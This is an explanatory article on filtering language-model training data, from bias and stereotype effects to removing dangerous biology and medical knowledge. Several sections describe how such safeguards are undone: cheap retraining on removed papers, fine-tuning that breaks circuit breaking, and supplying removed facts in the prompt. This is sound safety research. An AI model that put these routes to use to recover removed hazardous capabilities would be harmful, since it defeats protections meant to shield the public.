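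They suggest that the scrambled pages help because related words still occur together, so a model can learn that "France" and "Paris" are connected even from a sentence in the wrong order. By the same reasoning, a page of gibberish that often puts "nurse" near "she" could strengthen the association between the two words.

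## When removing text changes an association

A filter can remove most of a corpus without changing the strength of an association. The strength changes only if the filter removes sentences containing the association at a different rate than it removes other sentences on the same subject. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

### What a filter does to a proportion

Let x be a word such as "nurse" and y a word that may go with it, such as "she". P(y | x) is then the share of sentences about nurses that say "she". There are two ways to calculate the share of all nurse sentences that both say "she" and get through the filter. One is to take the sentences that say "she" and multiply by the rate at which the filter keeps them. The other is to take all the nurse sentences that the filter keeps and multiply by the share of those that say "she". Both give the same answer, so

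P(y | x) × P(kept | x, y) = P(kept | x) × P(y | x, kept)

and dividing by P(kept | x) gives

P(y | x, kept) = P(y | x) × P(kept | x, y) / P(kept | x)

The left-hand side is the proportion in the filtered training text. It equals the original proportion if the filter keeps "she" sentences about nurses at the same rate as nurse sentences in general, however low that rate is.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences about nurses, 8,000 with "she" and 2,000 with "he". (The numbers are invented.) The table shows how several treatments would affect them.

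| Treatment | "She" sentences | "He" sentences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4 to 1 |
| Remove 2.5% of each | 7,800 | 1,950 | 4 to 1 |
| Remove 5% of "she" and 1% of "he" | 7,600 | 1,980 | 3.84 to 1 |
| Delete "she" sentences until the two are equal | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Add a swapped copy of every sentence | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 to 1 |

The filter that removes 5% of the sentences with "she" and 1% of those with "he" barely changes the association, even though the first rate is five times the second. It keeps 95.8% of the sentences overall, so the share with "she" falls from 80% to 0.8 × 0.95 / 0.958, or about 79.3%. The ratio of "she" to "he" depends on how many sentences of each kind are left, and the filter keeps similar fractions of the two, 95% and 99%.

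To reach equality by deletion, a developer would have to remove 6,000 sentences, or 60% of the corpus's sentences about nurses. Nearly all of them would be harmless, such as a sentence in which a nurse checks her watch. The association comes from there being four times as many "she" sentences as "he" sentences. A toxicity filter would do little to change this even if it made no mistakes. If 5% of the "she" sentences were abusive and the filter removed exactly those, the ratio would fall from 4 to 1 to 3.8 to 1.

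The last row of the table shows counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each sentence with the gender terms swapped. It removes no text, but some of the copies will be odd, such as one about a male nurse on maternity leave after giving birth. Only experiments can show how much the method changes a trained model. The developer must also decide whether 1 to 1 is the right target, since most nurses are women and a corpus with equal numbers of male and female nurses would misstate who does the job.

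Filters weaken an association much more when it occurs mostly in text that is offensive for other reasons. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 sentences about migrants, 500 of which call them thieves. Most of the 500 would probably come from pages full of abuse, so a filter might remove 90% of them and only 2% of the rest. That would leave 50 sentences that call migrants thieves and 9,310 that don't, reducing the share from 5% to about 0.5%. The same filter might leave the nurse sentences almost untouched.

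### Comparing two groups

An association is a comparison, so what a filter does to sentences about surgeons also affects the association between "nurse" and "she". Epidemiologists have a formula for this, because they often study people who are not a random sample of the population. Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, used it to allow for people with severe COVID-19 who never reached hospital. It works with odds, meaning the number of "she" sentences divided by the number of "he" sentences, and with the odds ratio, which is the odds for nurses divided by the odds for surgeons. If K is the share of each kind of sentence that a filter keeps, then

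odds ratio after = odds ratio before × (K for nurse–she × K for surgeon–he) / (K for nurse–he × K for surgeon–she)

A filter that is equally likely to remove any sentence about nurses does not change the odds ratio, because its effect cancels between the numerator and denominator. The same is true of a filter that is equally likely to remove any sentence containing "she". Chung and Lin (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, describe the same cases for medical surveys, where selection that depends only on the exposure or only on the outcome does not bias the odds ratio.

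They also give an example with real data, from a Taiwanese health survey of 15,247 adults. Smokers were less likely than nonsmokers to have had a bowel examination called a proctoscopy (odds ratio 0.69). About 88% of the participants had agreed to let researchers link their answers to insurance records. Among those people alone the odds ratio was 0.76, so excluding the other roughly 12% raised it by about 10%.

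Filtering text can change a language model's predictions even when the odds ratio stays the same. Suppose that "she" has a probability of 0.6 after "nurse" and 0.2 after "surgeon", and that a filter removes half of all sentences with "she". The odds ratio stays at 6, but the two probabilities fall to about 0.43 and 0.11, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32. The model would write about women less often in every job.

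A filter can also create an association that the original corpus lacked. Suppose a corpus has 6,000 friendly sentences and 4,000 hostile ones about each of two groups. Members of the first group often use a reclaimed slur in friendly text. The slur is on the filter's blocklist, and hostile writers have learned to avoid it. The filter removes 40% of the friendly sentences about the first group and 10% of the hostile ones, leaving 3,600 of each. It removes 5% of both kinds for the second group. Hostile sentences now make up 50% of the text about the first group, up from 40%, and still 40% of the text about the second. Bender and colleagues warned of this effect in 2021. It requires only that the filter remove a larger share of the friendly text about a group than of the hostile text.

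### The DALL·E 2 filter

In 2022, while preparing DALL·E 2, a program that generates images from written descriptions, OpenAI found that its own filter had introduced a bias. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company had used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set the thresholds for high recall because it reasoned that it could teach a model more later but would struggle to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the pictures, most of which broke no rule.

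To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one on the full collection and the other on the filtered one. Given the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full collection produced more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered collection produced almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggested that the collection showed women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves might have been biased.

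These averages can't explain the CEO pictures. If women appeared in 20% of the original images of CEOs, and the filter removed 14% of those and 6% of the images of men, women would still appear in 18.6% of the rest. Either the filter removed a much larger share of the pictures of female executives than of pictures of women in general, or the model amplified a small change in its data. OpenAI gave no counts for CEO images, so it's hard to say which.

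A model can also appear to exaggerate an association because of how people measure it. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared the gender ratios in another image model's training data with those in its output, and the model seemed to amplify the link between gender and occupation considerably. Much of the gap arose because captions in the training data often stated a person's gender and the prompts did not, so the x in P(y | x) was slightly different for the data and the model. The two copies of GLIDE received the same prompt, so this can't explain the difference between them.

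To correct for this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its example was a dataset of half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the training penalty on each dog picture has the same effect as showing it twice, and restores the balance.

Real images don't come sorted into cats and dogs, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered collection or the filtered one. The weight for each image was

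weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gave an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, that image got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple because the aim was to find broad kinds of image that had become too rare, and a more powerful classifier might have learned exactly what the filter removed. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" both came within about 1% of their original values, and the model's pictures looked much more like those of the unfiltered copy.

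Reweighting reverses the formula by dividing by the rate at which the filter kept each kind of image. It only restores the original proportions, so it keeps the surplus of male CEOs that the model trained on unfiltered data had learned. It also requires information about what the filter removed, as Chung and Lin point out for surveys. OpenAI had the full collection, but an outside researcher with only the filtered one could not have calculated the weights.

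OpenAI made the filters less strict for the next version. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. OpenAI also relied on controls outside the image model, such as refusals by ChatGPT.

### Why a model differs from its corpus

The formula gives the proportions in the filtered corpus, but a model doesn't simply copy them. For *CLIP the Bias* (2024), researchers trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to test the effects of balancing the data. Balancing reduced the models' bias, but it was not enough to make them behave fairly in later use. Its effects on their quality were mixed.

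One reason is that a model uses the same parameters for all its predictions. When training adjusts them to fit a sentence about a midwife, the prediction for a similar sentence about a nurse changes too. If a developer balanced every sentence containing "nurse", the model would still train on plenty of text about midwives, carers and receptionists, and the associations in that text could carry over to nurses.

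*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measures how behaviours such as unsafe advice and excessive flattery spread in this way when a developer fine-tunes a model on one kind of task. For any two kinds of task, how strongly a model learned a behaviour on the first predicted how much of it appeared on the second, and roughly the same relationship held across model families and sizes. Changing the training settings generally could not reduce the spread without also reducing what the model learned on the original task. The experiments suggest that spreading is normal, though they cover only fine-tuning and don't show how far an association would spread in pretraining.

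Models can also learn from fragments too short for a filter to catch. The best-known case is GPT-2, which learned some French even though its developers had removed non-English web pages from its training data. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reports that GPT-2 scored 11.5 on a standard French-to-English translation test after being given a few pairs of English and French sentences as examples. The score is in BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The result surprised the researchers, so they searched the 40 gigabytes of training text for French. They found about 10 megabytes, or 0.025%, roughly one five-hundredth of what earlier translation systems of this kind had used.

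Much of the French was in English pages that quoted a little of it and explained it. One news report, for example, quoted a Canadian candidate's post in French and then gave its meaning in English. A filter that classifies whole pages would correctly label such a page as English. GPT-2's translations were poor, however. The best system trained without paired texts scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. GPT-2 already wrote good English, so a small amount of French helped it translate into English much more than into French.

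Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this case as a reason to filter single tokens instead of whole documents. They add that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing any knowledge of it. A classifier that looks for the subject would miss that text. Filtering could also miss part of a stereotype if a model learns it from sentences that don't mention the group.

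### Filtering by date

Historical language models are a useful test because the rule for what to remove is simple. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. A classifier removed documents that looked too recent. An earlier, smaller version could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name several of his New Deal laws. The larger model could also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later facts can enter the training data when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes.

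In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a corpus meant to end in 1913. The model still had some knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this knowledge to journals and other series that began before 1913 and continued for years afterwards. The catalogue gave every volume in a series the date of the first, so later volumes got into the corpus.

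Luo and colleagues also counted such leaks. Under lenient marking, the version of talkie tuned for conversation could explain 53.3% of the events it was asked about from before its cutoff and 0.9% of those from after it. The figures for their own model were at most 20.5% and 0.6%. Date filtering therefore removed nearly all knowledge of later events, at least the kind that direct questions bring out. Attitudes are harder to check, because nobody can say exactly when an attitude to nurses or migrants began. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may also have absorbed social values from after 1913, which they could detect only by drawing out particular replies and judging them.

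### Inferring what a filter removed

A model may even recover a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave five real cities invented names, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between these and other places. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The researchers used only places at least 2,000 km away and added small errors to the distances, so that the model couldn't rely on a memorised figure or a nearby place. None of the examples identified City 50337 or gave its location.

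The hidden city was Paris. One distance puts a city somewhere on a large circle around Sydney, and a few more leave only one point where all the circles meet. After training, the models correctly named the hidden cities 56% of the time on average. When choosing the local food from a list that included dishes of neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%. The inference seems to have happened during training, because a model that had not trained on the examples essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of them in its prompt.

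Filtering out every sentence that named the city would have achieved little here, because the model could identify it from the distances alone. The researchers were concerned about dangerous knowledge, such as facts about pathogens that a developer had removed from the corpus but that other documents still implied. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer such facts, because results were unreliable even on simple problems and the training sets were specially made. However, the models they tested are now several generations old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested.

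Later studies extended the finding to behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models trained to always pick the risky option could, in some circumstances, report that they were risky, though no training example had used the word. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then infer the name of at least one from sample replies typical of it.

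Models cannot always combine facts they have learned. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about invented people, such as their closest friends and birth dates. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but failed when they had to combine two without writing out the steps, for example to say when someone's closest friend was born. Training on combined facts helped them answer new questions about the people in those examples, but never about anyone else. This may be why the hidden cities were easier, since a model that has linked City 50337 to Paris can use everything it has already learned about Paris.

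None of these experiments removed a stereotype to see whether a model would recover it. The closest is another task in *Connecting the Dots*, in which each model was trained only on the results of single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. It takes at least 122 flips to tell the two coins apart with 90% confidence. The models' answers about the odds were often wrong, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently assigned more probability to 80%. This difference let the researchers identify the coin correctly for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A corpus in which 8,000 nurses are "she" and 2,000 are "he" has much the same form. If a filter deleted every sentence that calls nursing women's work, a model could still learn the proportion from the 10,000 individual nurses.

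## Filtering out knowledge of a subject

Data filters have worked best on specialised knowledge. Models learn facts as associations too, but a specialised laboratory method appears in relatively few documents, whereas "nurse" and "she" occur together throughout ordinary prose. Most documents that mention the method also contain technical terms that a filter can match, so a filter can remove most descriptions of it and leave other text largely alone. Since 2025, several teams have tested this by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then comparing their abilities.

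### Models without dangerous biology

In August 2025 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Deep Ignorance*. The paper focuses mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A developer can fine-tune such a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but anyone with a copy can usually undo this with a few hundred more training steps, each of which adjusts the parameters once. The researchers expected a model that had never learned the material to be much harder to misuse.

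WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, served as a harmless substitute for the dangerous knowledge. Specialists wrote the questions about virology, genetics and similar subjects. The questions are close to dangerous topics, but the answers are not dangerous in themselves.

To build the blocklist, a language model searched 15,231 scientific papers on these topics for terms that rarely occur in general text. Further checks reduced the list to 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. About a third of the test set was relevant, a much larger share than on the web, so precision on the real corpus was probably lower.

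A classifier could then review the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the corpus. The strong filter skipped this step and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage on higher-quality text. It was therefore a plain blocklist, like the one Google used for C4. Filtering was easier here than for C4, because the name of a virus has fewer innocent uses than the word "sex" and the researchers were willing to lose a lot of harmless virology. The weak filter used the blocklist alone for the main part and added the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

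Filtering added at most 0.83% to the compute needed to train a model. That figure is for the version that used both the blocklist and the classifier throughout, and it includes the compute used to build the classifier.

EleutherAI trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models saw some documents more than once, so every model trained on the same amount of text. The table shows the models' scores, with the average of four general tests in the last row.

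| Test | Random guessing | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP-Bio questions | 25% | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Questions that are hard to guess | 25% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Fill-in questions | 25% | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General tests | – | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The general tests covered school and university subjects, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. The average score barely changed under the strong filter and rose slightly under the weak one. On the test of school and university subjects, the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 percentage points and the weak one hardly lowered it. EleutherAI found no overall loss outside biology, but warned that removing so much text might affect a model in ways that standard tests don't measure.

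### Why multiple-choice scores mislead

The first row of the table makes the filters look weaker than they were. A program that always chose the longest answer would get 46% on WMDP-Bio, more than either filtered model. When EleutherAI gave three other language models the four answers without the question, the models chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. The second row leaves out the 405 questions that all three got right, so its scores depend less on guessing from the answer choices.

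The fill-in test goes further, because the model never sees the four answers side by side. A program adds each answer to the question in turn and measures how probable the model finds it:

score = (1/n) × [log P(token 1 | question) + … + log P(token n | question and earlier tokens)]

Dividing by n, the number of tokens in the answer, keeps long answers from losing just because of their length. The program takes the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. This method comes close to measuring an association directly. Under the strong filter, the model did no better than chance.

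The same model still scored about 35% on the hard-to-guess multiple-choice questions. It may have kept some relevant biology knowledge, or it may have ruled out unlikely answers by comparing them. EleutherAI also checked whether the filtered models scored lower because they were less used to the multiple-choice format. It trained an unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items, after removing any that matched the blocklist. Both improved by about two points, so the gap stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the filter removed knowledge, but not that it removed all of it.

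The unfiltered model was also weak. It scored only 11 points above chance on the fill-in questions, so there was little knowledge for the filter to remove. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 46%. A stronger model might learn more from the documents that a filter misses.

### Relearning as a test of removal

A model can fail a test on a subject and still contain knowledge of it. Developers often try to remove knowledge after pretraining by "unlearning", further training that disrupts the model's handling of a subject. The model then answers poorly, but a little retraining often restores its performance, much faster than a model could learn the subject from scratch. Researchers therefore retrain a model on the removed subject and measure how quickly its performance recovers. A fast recovery suggests the knowledge was still there.

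EleutherAI retrained its models on 24,453 papers about the removed topics, in two passes totaling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models treated with the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject.

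Another experiment retrained the models on Wikipedia articles instead of the removed papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working. General articles could hardly have taught the model much specialised virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change.

EleutherAI concedes that 10,000 training steps is not a lot in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run thousands. It expects good training text to be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000, and writing truly dangerous text would require rarer expertise.

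The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the final stage of pretraining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the papers to include both subtle and obvious errors. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and in several tests the models did better on the biology questions than before. EleutherAI suspects that even incorrect text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions because it used the vocabulary of biology.

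### When the information is in the prompt

A filter prevents a model from learning facts in pretraining, but a user can still supply them in the prompt. EleutherAI had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers that would be hard for a non-specialist to answer without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They had learned from other text how to find an answer in a passage, and that skill carried over to the removed subject.

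Filtering is less effective for a chatbot that can search the web. Even if the model's parameters hold no association between a question and its answer, the model can still give the answer when a search result contains it. Circuit breaking interfered with answers taken from the prompt, which is one reason to combine it with a filter, but retraining the model and supplying the abstract together defeated every combination of defences tested.

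### Anthropic's filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They compared pairs of models trained on equal numbers of documents. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure.

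Chance is 25%, so Chen and colleagues measured how much of the score above chance survived:

share remaining = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 67%

Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46% of the score above chance on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the models, training data and questions differed. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored closer to chance, so small errors had a larger effect on the percentage.

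Scores on prose, computer code and general knowledge did not drop significantly, and neither did scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects most at risk from an overly broad filter. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

Anthropic's work also shows that a classifier can do well in a test but poorly at filtering real data. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with instructions, sorted these better than a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task. But when the researchers used Sonnet to check what the small model had flagged in the real corpus, the combined filter slightly raised the score on weapons questions. They suspected that real web pages differed too much from Claude's examples, and ended up using the small model alone. They did not test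 how quickly the filtered models could relearn the subject.

### Filtering single tokens

Most filters keep or remove whole documents. If a news article about a greenhouse mentions food poisoning in one sentence, such a filter for medical text must either remove the whole article or keep the sentence. In January 2026 Rathi and Radford tested a filter that could remove just the medical words. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to show much dangerous ability. They tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

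To get examples of medical and non-medical tokens, the researchers first applied a sparse autoencoder to Gemma 2, a Google model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so all of "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not just "catheter". Finally, they trained a smaller classifier on the labels. It reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

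Rathi and Radford compared two ways of using the labels. Loss masking leaves the text as it is but drops the medical tokens from the training penalty:

penalty = −[m₁ log P(token 1) + m₂ log P(token 2 | token 1) + …]

Each m is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. With masking, training on the sentence "She swallowed the aspirin and slept" doesn't push the model to predict "aspirin", but the model still reads the word and learns to predict "slept" from it. Masking blocks the association from ordinary words to medical ones, but not from medical words to ordinary ones. Removal replaces "aspirin" with a blank marker and also drops the marker from the penalty, so the model never sees the word. Removal is more thorough, but it leaves gaps in the text.

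For the same loss of medical ability, both methods preserved more of the models' ability in biology than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford tested this on 521-million-parameter models, using thresholds that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. A document filter strict enough to catch short medical passages also removes a lot of the harmless text around them.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

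The effect of filtering grew with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a slowdown in compute:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering.

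These numbers are so large partly because extra compute improves prediction slowly. If the penalty on medical text were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented figure), a 7,000-fold slowdown would multiply the penalty by 7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56, and a 30-fold slowdown would multiply it by about 1.19. The model's answers to questions give a better idea of what it lost.

The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine. Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. The models trained with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, or less. One reply described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Document filtering did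 less damage to the answers.

When Rathi and Radford switched some of the labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, since even a poor classifier removes a larger share of medical text than of other text. A large enough model can then learn the other subjects from what remains, but this takes more compute. Stricter filtering also made models worse at everything.

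### Learning to refuse an unfamiliar subject

A model that knows little about medicine can still learn to recognise medical questions and refuse them. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

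Not every kind of filtering had this benefit. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned to tell the two apart well.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the model trained with removal learned to separate tokens it had trained on from tokens it hadn't. This is easy when a filter removes a subject's whole vocabulary. The distinction would help less with abuse, because most insulting sentences consist of words that also occur in harmless text. The filtered models could recognise medical text but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which fits their explanation.

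### Viral proteins

The least encouraging evidence comes from biology, where scientists use protein language models to study and design proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. Developers have removed viral sequences from the training data of some of these models to make misuse harder.

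In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, including AISI staff, tested this safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries in the training database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries.

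The filters worked selectively, and the effect grew with model size, as it had for medicine. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and their scores measured agreement with laboratory results, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were removed from the training data. On other proteins, the two versions improved by almost the same amount.

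The loss differed greatly between viruses, which the average doesn't show. Among the viral families with enough data to compare, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest filtered model's loss in ability to predict hidden letters. They were also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Filtering can only remove ability that a model would otherwise have gained, and the unfiltered models had gained little for some other families.

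When the researchers retrained the models on the removed sequences, the models regained nearly all the lost ability. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), which they priced at $47 to $79. Retraining also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, though this loss was much smaller than the gain on viral proteins. AISI (2026) describes the safeguard as effective and selective "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, likewise argue that filtering alone is not enough for biological models, although it has shown promise in language models.

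### Why the results differ

Putting the costs in the same units removes part of the difference. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. EleutherAI had described resistance to the same amount of training as strong because it was comparing filtering with methods that failed much sooner. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither filter would stop someone with the right text, the skill to retrain a model and $100.

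A third experiment gives a much lower figure for language models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and retrained a 1-billion-parameter model on medical articles. After 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table compares the three results.

| Model | Retraining text | Share of pretraining tokens | Ability measured |
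|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% | answering biology questions |
| Language model, 1 billion parameters | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% | predicting medical articles |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | up to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% | predicting viral proteins |

By this measure, the protein models were the hardest to retrain, and one of the two language models needed about 3,000 times as much text as the other. The choice of test probably explains much of the difference between the language models. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and common vocabulary, which takes few examples. Answering a question about a particular virus requires a specific fact, and the model may have to train on many papers before that fact appears often enough for it to learn. A quick recovery in prediction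 therefore doesn't show that the model has regained knowledge of the subject.

How filtering compares with unlearning also depends on the test. Rathi and Radford measured recovery by how well a model predicted medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, their document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much retraining as an unlearned model, while their model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much. EleutherAI tested models with questions about facts and found an advantage of more than ten times for document filtering.

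Model size also matters, but its effect differed between experiments. For protein models, the compute needed to restore prediction rose from less than 0.5 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters to at least 14 at 3 billion, and the larger models also needed more text. Maiwald and colleagues think this compute requirement could become a real obstacle for much larger models. In the medical experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the document-filtered models needed slightly less text as they grew, from 0.13 million tokens at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at 1 billion, possibly because larger language models can use more of what they have learned elsewhere. The models in all these experiments were far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so extrapolating from either trend is risky.

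Access to the removed material may matter more than computing costs. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, and medical articles are also easy to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing the sequences out of their estimate. Collecting the text could cost far more than the retraining if a subject's best sources are secret or scattered. The protein results offer some support for restricting access to data, because the models relied on examples from each viral family and did not readily generalize from other families.

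Developers may also be able to make relearning slower. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi used some of the medical documents they had removed for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, this raised the retraining needed from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, with little effect on general text. Even the larger amount is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

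Fine-tuning on permitted data can restore some of what a filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This improved its predictions about mutations in viral proteins, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so most of the difference between the two remained. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no such effect on the biology scores in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because the articles had much less in common with the removed subject.

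## Filtering out toxic language and stereotypes

Most stereotypes lack the specialised vocabulary that made biology easier to filter. Stereotyping and insulting people are also propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way, which a model can have without knowing any particular fact. Experiments on filtering training data to reduce propensities have had mixed results. Removing toxic sentences made one small model less prone to stereotyping, but training another only on safe text made it more willing to help with harmful requests.

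### How researchers measure stereotypes

Researchers usually measure a stereotype by comparing how a model treats two versions of the same sentence, since there is no right answer to check as there is with a biology question. StereoSet, a test from 2020, offers three ways to fill a gap or continue a text. In an invented example, the sentence "My Scottish neighbour is very ___" has the options "stingy", which fits a stereotype, "generous", which contradicts it, and "circular", which makes no sense. A model that prefers "circular" hasn't learned enough language for the test to mean much. CrowS-Pairs, also from 2020, uses pairs of whole sentences, such as "My grandmother couldn't work the new phone" and "My granddaughter couldn't work the new phone".

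In both tests, a program checks which version the model finds more probable:

score = 100 × (items where the model prefers the stereotype / all items)

A score of 50, which researchers treat as unbiased, means that the model prefers the stereotype in half of the items and its opposite in the other half. The score counts preferences but does not measure their strength. If a filter cuts the odds of "stingy" against "generous" from 4:1 to 1.1:1, the association is almost gone, but the item still counts as stereotyped. If the odds instead fell from 1.01:1 to 0.99:1, the item would no longer count as stereotyped, although the association had barely changed.

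A model that has learned nothing will also score about 50, because it chooses at random. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compared nine small models and 16 standard ones. In both groups, models that were better at language tended to be more biased, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.75. A filter that only makes a model worse at language can therefore appear to make it fairer.

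BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is closer to ordinary use. A model might read a short scene in which a boy and a girl both took a maths test, then answer a question about which of them failed. If the scene doesn't include that information, the right answer is that there is no way to tell, and a model that names the girl is relying on a stereotype. Another version includes the answer, to check whether the model follows the evidence when it contradicts the stereotype.

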